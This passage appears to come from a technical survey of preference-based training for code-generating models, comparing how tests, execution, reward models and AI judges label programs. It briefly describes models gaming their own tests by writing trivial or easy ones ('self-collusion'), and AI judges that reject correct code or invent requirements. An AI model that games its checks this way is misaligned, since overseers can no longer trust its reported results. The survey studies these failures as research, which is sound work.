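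| CodeLlama-7B | 34.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.6 | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6 | 71.8 | 74.4 |

Training on self-labelled pairs from every problem made two of the three models worse. ConSelf improved all three, and for DeepSeek-Coder it needed only 6,372 pairs instead of 46,734. ConSelf still used some outside help, since it relied on a separate validation set to choose the limit on H and on test inputs that people had supplied.

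Fan and colleagues filter tasks in a similar way before reinforcement learning. They keep a problem only if its pass matrix has rank at least 2, which rules out matrices where every program passes every test or where all tests produce the same pattern of results. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 990 of about 5,000 problems.

### When a model's own tests are good enough

Filtering does nothing to improve the tests themselves, and DSTC's first rule depends on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when counting passed tests favours correct programs. They assume, as B4 does, that a correct program passes exactly the correct tests. Let v be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and w the chance that it passes a wrong one. Each test then gives a correct program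 an average lead over a wrong one of

μ = v(1 − a) − (1 − v)w

Each added test makes the count more reliable if μ is positive and less reliable if μ is negative. In one of the team's runs, a was 42.2% and w was 14.7%. At those rates, μ is positive only if more than about 20% of the tests are correct.

Small models do not always reach that level. The tests that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote were correct 41.3% of the time on MBPP, 20.6% on LiveCodeBench and 7.2% on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Even on the Codeforces problems, picking the program that passed the most tests out of 16 raised the score from 6.7% to 9.1%. Wrong programs there probably pass wrong tests less often than the example assumes.

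Counting passed tests can also lower accuracy. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 38.6% of MBPP with its single most probable answer, but only 35.0% when it sampled several programs and ranked them by its own tests.

### Training the test writer too

A model that writes better tests can label its own programs better, so several teams now train models to write programs and tests together. *Learning to Solve and Verify* is the closest to DSTC, because it trains with DPO and has the model label everything itself. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 103,000 problems, along with programs and tests for them. If at least one program passed all of a problem's tests, the method treated the tests and the passing programs as correct and used the failing programs as rejected answers. It also paired tests that shared an input, choosing the one with the accepted output and rejecting one with a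 different output that the model had proposed.

Only 45% of the problems produced such an agreement in the first round. Accepting programs that passed any number of tests doubled the number of pairs but lowered the MBPP score to 36.0%. Requiring programs to pass more than 75% of the tests worked about as well as requiring them to pass all. DSTC sets no such minimum.

After three rounds of SFT followed by DPO, the model's scores rose from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench. Its expected outputs for LiveCodeBench inputs were right 41.5% of the time, up from 20.1%. But the tests became only slightly stricter, with the share of wrong programs that passed them falling from 20.8% to 18.6%.

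That gap between valid and strict tests is a recurring problem. A model rewarded for valid tests can simply write trivial ones. Even before training, 99.4% of the tests that Qwen3-4B wrote for LiveCodeBench in Fan and colleagues' study were valid, but the average test caught only 9.3% of planted bugs. Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, therefore rewards a test only if every correct program passes it, and the reward is proportional to the number of wrong programs that fail it. After training with this reward, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests on LiveCodeBench that were correct rose from 28.6% to 57.7%. The accuracy of its first answers rose from 26.9% to 31.2%. When it generated 16 answers and chose the one that passed the most tests, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 42.7%.

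A model has a stronger incentive to write easy tests if it also writes the program being tested and can see that program. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion and avoids it by training two models with opposed rewards, one for passing tests and the other for making programs fail. With 7-billion-parameter models, this raised the average of three benchmarks from 68.4% to 70.7%. A single model that wrote its tests without seeing the program reached 70.4%, so using two models made little difference at that size.

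Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, kept a single model but based the reward on how much a test's results reveal about each program's quality, so a test that every program passes gets no reward. They also removed tests that produce the same pattern of passes and failures as another test, since these add no information. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for CURE's model and 30.2% before training.

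All three of these methods rely on an outside source to determine whether a program is correct. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that CURE doesn't need reference programs but still needs reference tests. Nunez and Najafirad explicitly use reference tests. Code-A1 runs every generated test on a reference program and replaces any wrong expected output, which removes the errors that DSTC has to work around.

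*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) partly avoids the need for expected outputs. It uses KTO to train a model to write inputs that crash some, but not all, of the model's own programs, because a crash can be detected without knowing the right answer. These inputs don't catch programs that run without crashing but return the wrong output, so ACE also scores programs on existing tests and uses the best ones for SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 30.4% to 38.9% on LiveCodeBench, and its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose from 43.7% to 49.9%.

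It is less clear that training in this way without outside labels lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Fan and colleagues' method improved three models without such labels, and on each, CodeT's rule gave better results than DSTC's rule of counting passed tests. But they measured only first answers, as did *Learning to Solve and Verify*. First answers can improve simply because the model more often gives a solution it could already find by sampling. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) trained a model on the outputs that most of its own programs agreed on, then looked for gains beyond this. First answers improved on both old and new tasks, but the experiments gave no evidence that the trained model could solve problems the original couldn't already solve by sampling.

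## Finding the faulty part of a program (Target-DPO and Step-KTOder)

Better tests detect faulty programs more reliably, but they don't locate the fault. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the mean, sample variance and standard deviation of a list of ages. Sample variance divides by one less than the number of ages, so a program without a special case for a single age crashes on such a list, even if all its other lines are right. The methods described so far would mark the whole program as rejected, including the correct line that computes the mean. *GAW-PO* (2026) makes the same point about DPO in general, where every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rejected answer contributes to training, although few may be at fault.

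How much this matters depends on the loss. The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If two programs open with the same ten lines, those lines add the same amount to Δc and Δr. DPO subtracts one from the other, so the shared opening contributes nothing to the gradient. After the first difference, the cancellation is only partial. A closing line such as `return total` follows correct code in one program and faulty code in the other, so DPO makes the same line more likely in one context and less likely in a very similar one. KTO has no such cancellation, so it penalizes every line of a failing program.

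### CodeFlow: pairs made by repairing code

Wu and colleagues first called their method IterPref and published it as Target-DPO at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They build pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests.
2. If the program fails the tests, the model gets the error message and revises the program, up to five times.
3. The version that passes becomes the chosen program, and a randomly picked earlier version becomes the rejected one.
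4. A script finds the longest sequence of lines that both versions contain in the same order. All other lines count as changed.

At first, 36.7% of the programs passed, and 67.5% passed after the revisions. A program that passes at once has no earlier failed version to pair it with, so the pairs come from the 31% of tasks that were solved only after revision. Five separate attempts per task, without error messages, solved 51.9%. On tasks that the revisions had not solved, 15 new attempts solved 4.0%. Wu and colleagues describe these tasks as extremely challenging, but wrong tests could also explain the result, since correct programs would fail them.

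Wrong tests are also more dangerous here than with separately sampled programs, where a reversed pair normally needs two separate labelling errors. In a repair, one wrong test can cause both. The error message often shows the expected value, and the model edits the program to match it. If that value is wrong, the model may turn a correct program into a wrong one, reversing the pair.

Wu and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand and found that all the tests matched their tasks, though many were simple and might miss edge cases. However, the example they print has two faulty tests. The task is to list the first N terms of an arithmetic sequence, and one test expects exactly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so the obvious solution fails. Another test expects an empty list when N is 3.5, a case the task never mentions.

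The process produced about 104,000 pairs. Simple rules cut these to 84,000 by removing pairs with:

- only comments among the rejected program's changed lines, or more than 20 such lines
- a program longer than 2,048 tokens
- two programs with the same syntax tree

The team then used GPT-4o to remove pairs whose programs differed only in details such as formatting and variable names, rather than in their logic. This left 59,000 pairs, a dataset the team calls CodeFlow.

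### The masked loss

Target-DPO changes one term of the DPO loss:

Target-DPO loss = −log σ(β·Δc − β·Δr*)

Δr* = Σ [log π(token) − log πref(token)], summed over the changed lines of the rejected program only

Each token's probability still depends on the task and all the tokens before it. The chosen program's term, Δc, covers the whole program as before.

The mask stops training from penalizing correct lines in the rejected program, but it also makes Target-DPO work partly like SFT on the chosen program. In plain DPO, an opening shared by both programs cancels out. Target-DPO ignores the opening in the rejected program but still counts it in the chosen one, so training raises its probability. If the log-probability of the opening rises by 2 and nothing else changes, the plain DPO loss stays at 0.693, while the Target-DPO loss with β = 0.1 falls to −log σ(0.2), or 0.598. When a repair only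 adds lines, such as a missing check for an empty list, the rejected program has no changed lines, and the loss only raises the chosen program's probability.

Raising the probability of the whole chosen program seems essential. When Wu and colleagues trained on only the changed lines of both programs, the model lost much of its basic ability to write code.

### Where Target-DPO's gains come from

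The table shows the average of nine pass@1 scores: HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, four BigCodeBench scores and LiveCodeBench. StarCoder2 has no average before training because some of its scores are missing.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Target-DPO | Target-DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
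| StarCoder2-15B | – | 30.4 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 |

Plain DPO on the same pairs did not improve any of the three models for which a starting average is given. Adding an SFT term to plain DPO barely helped (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 41.4), although SFT alone on the chosen programs worked well. Penalizing rejected programs that were nearly identical to the chosen ones evidently harmed the models, and the mask removed that harm.

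Most of the large gain for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came from imitation, however. This is a base model, which had not yet gone through instruction training. On an average that gives equal weight to HumanEval, MBPP and the two full versions of BigCodeBench, it scored:

- 53.3 before training
- 61.0 after SFT on the rejected programs
- 63.0 after SFT on the chosen programs
- 65.0 after Target-DPO with an SFT term

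Training on GPT-4o's broken programs therefore produced about two thirds of the full gain. Wu and colleagues take the two-point gap between the SFT runs as evidence that their tests can separate good code from bad. The gap also shows that little of the total gain depended on which program was correct. For CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which was already instruction-tuned, SFT raised the average of seven scores from 58.4 to 60.2, and Target-DPO raised it to 62.5.

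Target-DPO was very sensitive to which lines it penalized. For the same CodeQwen model, penalizing one or two extra lines on either side of each change cut its average across six scores from 69.6 to 64.1, below the 65.6 it had before training. Such a large effect from a line or two of context is surprising, and repeated runs would help show whether it is stable. The choice of rejected version mattered less. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 64.4 with a random earlier version, 63.7 with the last failing one and 62.2 with the first.

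Wu and colleagues also report that Target-DPO, starting from the DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B base model, averaged 66.2 on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, compared with 60.9 for CodeDPO and 59.3 for PLUM. But they copied the CodeDPO and PLUM scores from the original papers, and neither method trained on programs written by GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the mask.

### More weight on the middle (Focused-DPO)

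*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used a softer version of this idea. The model being trained writes ten programs and tests per task, and the method uses CodeDPO's scores to sort the programs into correct and incorrect. It then looks for a correct and an incorrect program that share a long opening and ending. It doubles the weight of the part in between and ignores the ending of the incorrect program.

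To show that this middle part matters, the team had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct continue unfinished programs. It produced passing code 90.0% of the time after a correct middle and 3.2% of the time after an incorrect one. The model can't go back and delete a bug it has already written, which makes the gap less surprising.

With 5,000 pairs, this model's average on the two HumanEval and two MBPP benchmarks rose from 82.5 to 85.3, compared with 84.0 for plain DPO. Raising the weight from two to five lowered the average to 79.3. Treating everything between a shared opening and ending as the faulty part is also imprecise, because correct lines may lie between two separate changes. When Wu and colleagues tried this approach in Target-DPO, the average fell from 64.4 to 61.9.

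### Testing one function at a time (Step-KTOder)

Target-DPO infers the location of a fault from what a repair changed, but a repair can also rewrite lines that were fine. Step-KTOder, introduced in August 2026 in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, tests the parts of a program directly:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct takes a known solution from one of two training sets, TACO or APPS, and rewrites it as several functions. The team keeps this reference program only if it still passes the dataset's tests.
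2. The same model proposes test inputs for each function. The expected outputs come from running the reference program.
3. The model being trained gets the reference program with the bodies of its functions removed, and fills them in. It does this eight times per problem.
4. Each of its functions replaces the matching one in the reference program and runs on that function's tests. The model's complete program also runs on the dataset's tests.

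Taking expected outputs from a working solution avoids the most common fault in tests written by language models. Testing each function inside the reference program also keeps errors elsewhere in the model's program from affecting the label. Rerunning the tests inside the model's own program gave the same result for 89.4% of functions.

These advantages require problems with a known solution that splits into functions. Only 5,018 problems met this condition, and most of them were fairly easy. The model also starts with the problem already divided into parts, so it gets no practice in planning a program.

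Step-KTOder adds the function labels to ordinary KTO:

Step-KTOder loss = KTO loss of the program + λstep · (1/n) · Σ KTO loss of each function

Here n is the number of functions, λstep is 1, and the sum leaves out functions without a valid test. If fewer than two functions have labels, only the loss for the whole program applies.

Step-KTOder's formula only partly preserves the correct functions in a failing program, although the paper describes the method as preserving them. The paper's example is a program with three correct functions and one faulty one. At the start of training, the program's loss pushes down the probability of all four functions with equal strength, say 1. The function labels add a push of 1/4, upwards for the correct functions and downwards for the faulty one. The total push is therefore 1.25 downwards on the faulty function and 0.75 downwards on each correct one. Doubling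 λstep would further reduce the penalty on correct functions, but it slightly lowered several scores in the paper's experiments.

### Whether the function labels find the fault

The best evidence that the labels are accurate is a repair experiment on failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions. Replacing the failing functions with their reference versions fixed 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly picked functions fixed 32.9%, presumably because some of those picks were faulty, and replacing functions that had passed their tests fixed only 1.2%. In the quarter of programs that stayed broken after their failing functions were replaced, some of the fault probably lay in functions that had passed weak tests or had no tests.

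The team also deliberately altered the reference functions, for example by reversing a comparison or changing a constant. The tests caught 92.6% of 27,958 altered versions. Such changes are often easier to catch than a plausible misunderstanding. In one task about matching left and right shoes, the model's program checked whether all the sizes were different instead of whether the two sides matched. The only valid test for that function used an empty list, so the wrong function passed.

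That program failed the dataset's tests although all its labelled functions passed theirs. The opposite also happens. In a scheduling problem, one function calculated too few time slots for some inputs, but the program passed because the dataset's tests never used such inputs. Whole-program labelling would mark all of that program's code as good, whereas the function label reveals the bug.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, most of Step-KTOder's improvement over ordinary KTO depended on keeping these conflicts. Ordinary KTO scored 11.5% on BigCodeBench's hard tasks and 11.6% on LiveCodeBench, while Step-KTOder scored 12.8% and 12.7%. Without the conflicting labels, Step-KTOder's scores fell to 11.5% and 11.9%. Where the labels agree, function labels mostly change how strongly each part of the program counts. Where they conflict, function labels can also change whether a part is rewarded or penalized,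 for example by penalizing a faulty function in a program that passes.

Whole-program labels are still necessary. Training on function labels alone gave 10.0% on the hard tasks and 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, below ordinary KTO on both.

### Why Target-DPO gained so little in a later comparison

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* also includes a new trial of Target-DPO, using Target-DPO's original 59,000 pairs. The table shows the average of seven pass@1 scores from the same benchmarks as before, but with only two from BigCodeBench.

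| Model | Before | DPO | Target-DPO | KTO | Step-KTOder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

Target-DPO changed the averages by −1.7 to +0.4 points. In the original experiments, it added 11.4 points to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and more than 3 to each of the two instruction-trained models.

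The choice of models explains only part of the difference. All four models in the later trial were already instruction-trained, so they had less to learn from imitating GPT-4o's programs. But the instruction-trained models in the original trial also improved.

The later trial also used much lighter training. Wu and colleagues updated all of a model's weights over three passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for models of this size. The later team made one pass with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, and used a learning rate one twentieth as high. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training, so these models may not have changed much. Plain DPO, trained with the same settings on different pairs, gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The trial shows that Target-DPO's gains don't hold for every model and training setup, but it doesn't refute the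 original results.

It also does not show that function labels are better than masked lines, because Step-KTOder trained on programs written by the learner itself and used twice the learning rate of Target-DPO. The comparison between Step-KTOder and KTO is cleaner because both methods used the same programs and settings. Over three runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, Step-KTOder averaged 12.8% on the hard BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 11.3% for KTO, and 12.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.9%. The other five scores differed by at most 0.2 points. The advantage is consistent but small, about two tasks out of 148 on the hard set.

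### Execution labels against AI-judge labels

An AI judge could label code just by reading it, which would save the effort of running every function. Step-KTOder tested this by giving GPT-5.4 mini 88,469 functions with their tests and asking whether each function would pass. The model's answer matched the actual result for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

Overall agreement was 73.2% on a sample with about as many failing functions as passing ones. In the training data, however, passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. At that ratio, agreement would drop to about 64%, and 56% of the functions that the judge marked as faulty would actually pass. Its "pass" verdicts would be right about 96% of the time, so they might still be useful by themselves, though the team didn't try this.

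Training on the judge's function labels worked worse than ordinary KTO, which uses no function labels. On BigCodeBench's hard tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 9.5% with the judge's labels, 11.5% with ordinary KTO, and 12.8% with execution labels. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 11.2%, 11.6%, and 12.7%.

Other judges also reject too much correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models a task description and either a correct or a buggy program, without tests. The table shows the percentage of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected under three prompts.

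| Judge | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

Every model rejected more correct code when asked for a fix than when asked only for a verdict. The request seems to encourage a model to find something to fix. In nearly half of the 4,190 mistaken rejections across all benchmarks, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in another 14.1% it invented a requirement. Some rejections may have been justified, since the EvalPlus project found errors in about 11% of HumanEval's own solutions, but that is too few to explain the rejection rates. GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs with the simplest prompt and none with the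 other two.

Not all judges have this bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes earlier work in which smaller and open models often accepted incorrect code. A developer would therefore have to measure how often a judge accepts incorrect code and how often it rejects correct code before using its labels.

Stronger judges do better but still make many mistakes. In *Delulu* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex judged correct and incorrect ways of filling a gap in a program, and got both right in 56% to 90% of cases. These figures probably understate its ability, because a language model had supplied the answer key and nobody had yet checked it by running the code.

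A judge can also compare two programs directly, which matches the format DPO needs. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, such as a passing and a failing program. Direct comparison worked better than scoring each answer separately, and models that reason at length before answering did best. Even the small Qwen3-8B beat some specially trained judges with up to 70 billion parameters. But swapping the order of the two answers could change a judge's accuracy substantially. Exactly one answer in each benchmark pair is also guaranteed to be correct, whereas 61.4% of the pairs in the DSTC data were ties, which have no right answer for a judge that must pick the correct program.

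## Pairs from code changes, planted bugs and training runs

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a general AI judge can train a reward model to score code. That takes many pairs, so several teams gather them from material that already exists or is easy to make. They use files from before and after a programmer's change, working programs with deliberately broken copies, and programs generated during reinforcement learning. Teams mainly use these pairs to train reward models. A developer who wants pairs for DPO can then use the reward model to label programs written by the model being trained.

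*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) presents the largest open collection, with more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. Its labels cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

| Source | Pairs | Chosen program | Rejected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes on GitHub | 126,586 | The file after the change | The file before it |
| Code search data | 77,153 | Code that matches a query | A near miss for the same query |
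| Planted bugs | 54,969 | An existing solution | The same solution with bugs added |
| Speed and memory datasets | 46,431 | The more efficient program | The less efficient one |
| Security datasets | 39,044 | Code with a weakness repaired | Code with the weakness |
| CodeScaler | 2,896 | A program that passes all tests | One that passes most of them |
| Contest repairs | The rest | The repaired program | The faulty one |

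### Changes that programmers made

CodeFavor, the 2024 project by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (also published as *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*), had already trained preference models on code changes, using two kinds of pairs. For the first kind, according to the project's code page on ecosyste.ms, a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B turns code changes from the EditPackFT dataset into tasks with two answers. For the second, the much smaller Llama 3 8B writes an answer, and the large model criticizes and revises it. The revision becomes the chosen program.

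A critique is weak evidence that the first answer was worse. Jin and Chen found that judges reject more correct code when asked for a fix as well as a verdict, so a critic will probably try to fix some programs that already worked. The large model also contributes to every chosen program in these pairs and to none of the rejected ones, so a preference model could lower its loss by learning to recognize the large model's style, whether or not the code is better.

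Themis uses far more changes and filters them in several steps:

1. A database query finds changes to a single file in openly licensed projects. It skips changes whose description is very short or says nothing useful, such as "wip" (work in progress).
2. Language models suggest search terms for each quality, such as "edge case" for correctness and "memory leak" for memory use. The changes found this way train a small classifier for each quality, which then picks out others like them.
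3. The team keeps only changes that a project accepted through a pull request, where other developers can review a proposal, and that nobody later reversed.
4. Several large open models compare the old and new files and rate the change from 1 (no improvement, or harm) to 5 (a great improvement) on the quality in question. The team drops changes that serve several purposes or have no clear one.
5. A language model writes a task that either version could answer, in the style of, say, a contest problem or a web search.

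Filtering matters because raw code changes yield many useless pairs. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an older dataset of 65,455 Java methods from before and after a bug fix. About 15% of the pairs differ only in minor spacing or formatting, and another 5% to 8% show no meaningful difference. If the two groups don't overlap, at least a fifth of the pairs would be ties on correctness.

Themis's third and fourth steps should remove most such pairs, but neither runs the code. A project's acceptance of a change shows that its developers wanted it, but not that the old version was wrong. The AI ratings aren't independent of the assumption that the new version is better. The prompt marks which file is old and which is new, and describes the author as a colleague assigned to improve the code, though it also warns the judge not to trust the author's description. A stricter check would hide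 the order of the files and keep only the pairs where the judges still preferred the new version.

The last step creates a different problem for correctness. Under the prompt's instructions, the task must be one that would be equally likely to lead a developer to either version. Suppose a change makes a function return 0 for an empty list instead of crashing. A task that fits both versions equally well can't specify what the function should do with an empty list. A reward model can still learn from the pair that handling unusual inputs is good practice, but not how to check a program against a stated requirement.

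### Contest repairs and search results

Contest repairs have more reliable labels. *RunBugRun* (2023) collects faulty and repaired programs that people submitted to programming contests. All of them compile, so the pairs concern logic errors rather than code that fails to start, and a developer can run the older program to check that it really fails. A wrong repair may still pass weak contest tests, in which case the pair is tied. The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation, because contest programs are short and self-contained, unlike most files on GitHub.

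For each query in the search data, Themis takes the matching code as the chosen answer and draws the rejected one from the ten closest near misses, favouring those ranked highest. The rejected code may be good code that answers a different question, so these pairs teach a reward model to check whether a program fits the request. But the rejected code may also be a valid answer that the dataset doesn't list, which is more likely the closer the near miss is.

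### Planted bugs

To plant bugs, Themis takes tasks and solutions from existing training sets such as OSS-Instruct and prompts a language model to break each solution. The bugs should be errors in logic or algorithms, though small syntax errors are allowed, and the model must keep the program's structure as far as possible. Names and comments must not hint at the bug. The model must also explain what it broke.

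This doesn't guarantee that the altered program is worse. Some edits may be harmless, as with PLUM's planted bugs, and the original may already have been wrong. The prompt describes the original solutions as validated, but language models wrote many of the answers in these training sets. The model's explanation can't replace a test, because it can sound confident and still be wrong.

Several reward models have been trained on Code-Preference-Pairs, a separate set of planted bugs. *RLHF + Code*, a list of datasets by mayankagarwal on Hugging Face, gives the set's size as 54,000 rows. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits the set to *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), but the set was on the Hugging Face list by early 2025, and *R-Align* only used 8,000 of the pairs.

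Code-Preference-Pairs introduces bugs into working programs and matches each broken version with a corrected one. It then removes surface clues, such as comments about the error. Otherwise, a broken program might contain a comment like "wrong index here", and a reward model could pick the right answer in every such pair by detecting the comment, without learning anything about indexes.

Removing comments about the error doesn't remove every clue. The comment "stop before the last item" may remain above a loop that now includes the last item. A reward model can detect that mismatch without reading the task. Detecting such mismatches is useful, but it won't help with a program whose comments accurately describe its own wrong behaviour, as a language model's comments often do.

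As a check, Chen and colleagues had a 397-billion-parameter model compare the two answers in every pair they collected, without seeing the label, and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the label. This should remove many pairs with harmless edits, but it also removes pairs with real bugs that are too subtle for the model to notice.

Subtle bugs are where reward models most need help. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, trained small reward models on passing and failing programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They first put all the code through an automatic formatter, which removes differences in layout. They then measured how often each method of choosing the best of 64 programs found a correct one on CodeContests:

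| Programs considered | Most common program | Program scored highest by the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Those that passed the first test | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Those that passed the first ten tests | 17.1% | 18.1% |

Running every test found a correct program 20.7% of the time. A single test helped far more than the reward model, which added only about one point after the tests had removed the obvious failures. On HumanEval, where most of the sampled programs were correct, the reward model scored 81.4% without tests, while choosing the most common program scored 84.2%.

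The reward model was already good at detecting syntax errors. Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 97 out of 128, near the bottom, while programs that the tests removed averaged 65, about the middle. Many of the wrong programs it ranked near the top had errors of only a few characters in otherwise correct code.

Planted bugs provide pairs that differ in just this way, so they may suit reward models better than they suited the models PLUM trained on them, whose scores all fell. A reward model only assigns scores, so training it on a broken copy doesn't make any model less likely to write the correct lines around the bug. But nobody has compared the two uses on the same set of planted bugs, and PLUM's bugs came from a script rather than a language model.

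### Programs left over from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on code produces a large number of programs with test results attached, and developers normally discard them after each training step. CodeScaler, the method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, turns them into pairs:

1. Train Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems with verified tests, and save the programs that it writes along the way.
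2. Treat a program as chosen if it passes every test for its problem, and as rejected if it fails any.
3. Add further pairs in which the rejected program is a solution to a different problem.
4. Train a reward model on all the pairs.

Saving programs throughout training gives more variety than sampling from one finished model. Programs from early in training contain crude errors, while later ones contain subtler errors. The labels depend on the tests, so the team chose this problem set to avoid the noisy pairs that weak tests would produce.

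Using solutions to other problems as rejected answers trains a reward model to use the task as well as the code when it scores an answer. If both programs in every pair attempt the same task, the model can do quite well by judging whether code looks careful and complete, with little regard for the task. It then gives a correct sorting function a high score even when the task is to find the shortest path through a network. The rejected label is almost certain to be right, since a program for one contest problem very rarely solves another. But these pairs are easy to judge, and they don't teach the model to detect subtle bugs.

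To use the reward model in reinforcement learning, the team had to guard against code that looks plausible but can't run. Their final reward is

R = ln(1 + e^s) if the answer contains one complete block of valid code, and 0 otherwise

where s is the reward model's score. Raw scores can be negative, so without this step an invalid answer with a reward of 0 could beat a valid program with a score of −3. The formula turns −3 into 0.05 and 2 into 2.13, which keeps the order of valid programs and puts all of them above 0.

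The next table compares rewards used during training on the 24,000 problems. Each score is the average percentage of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and a set of Codeforces problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork's general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues' code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
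| The tests themselves | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.3 |

A reward model trained on test results can provide better rewards for training than the tests themselves. The training method, GRPO, compares each program's reward with those of other programs for the same problem. If all of them fail, the tests give them the same reward, and the model being trained learns nothing from them. A reward model can still rank them, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to these finer differences in reward.

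The reward model had already trained on labelled solutions to the same 24,000 problems, so the comparison doesn't test it on unfamiliar tasks. The team also credits part of the model's lead over the other reward models to the validity check and the reward formula, so the table doesn't isolate the value of the pairs. When the learners trained on problems from KodCode or rStar-Coder instead, CodeScaler led those datasets' own tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

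In a larger run, the team added synthetic problems to bring the total to 44,000 and used only the reward model's scores. Qwen3-8B-Base rose to 39.6%, one point higher than with the original 24,000 problems. The team describes this run as needing no test cases, which is true of the learner's training, but the reward model had been trained on pairs labelled by tests.

### What training on Themis adds

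The Themis team removed near-duplicates and pairs with more than 4,096 tokens, trivial code, non-English tasks, or tasks that read like garbled text. To keep test questions out of the training data, a process called decontamination, the team also removed any pair whose task shared a run of 13 words with a task in one of five reward-model benchmarks. This check compares only the wording of tasks, so the team also took the GitHub changes for training from different projects and an earlier period than those in its own benchmark. The training changes date from before March 2019, and the benchmark changes date from June 2019 to January 2021.

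Paul and colleagues then trained six reward models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Training began with about 110,000 general preference pairs and continued with the code pairs. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(s(c) − s(r)) − λ·log p(c | x) + μ·(s(c) + s(r))²

The first term raises the chosen program's score s(c) above the rejected program's score s(r). The second, an SFT term, preserves the model's ability to write the chosen program, and the third keeps scores close to zero. The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, which would reward extreme scores. An instruction specifies which quality the model should score. It names one quality in 65% of training examples, lists them all in 20% and names none in 15%.

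On the Themis team's benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Themis model picked the better program 89.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for CodeScaler's model of the same size. The 32-billion-parameter Themis model reached 91.8%. Much of the gap between Themis and CodeScaler came from qualities other than correctness. On security, the smaller Themis model scored 93.3% and CodeScaler 73.3%. A version trained only on Themis's correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed, where guessing would give 50%.

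For correctness, the lead depends on where the test pairs come from. The next table shows accuracy in percent on four parts of the benchmark.

| Reward model | Bugs planted by hand in HumanEval solutions | Repairs to LeetCode-style programs | Contest repairs | GitHub changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 8 billion parameters | 98.6 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 99.0 | 97.5 | 85.6 | 75.9 |
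| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 98.9 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 77.5 |
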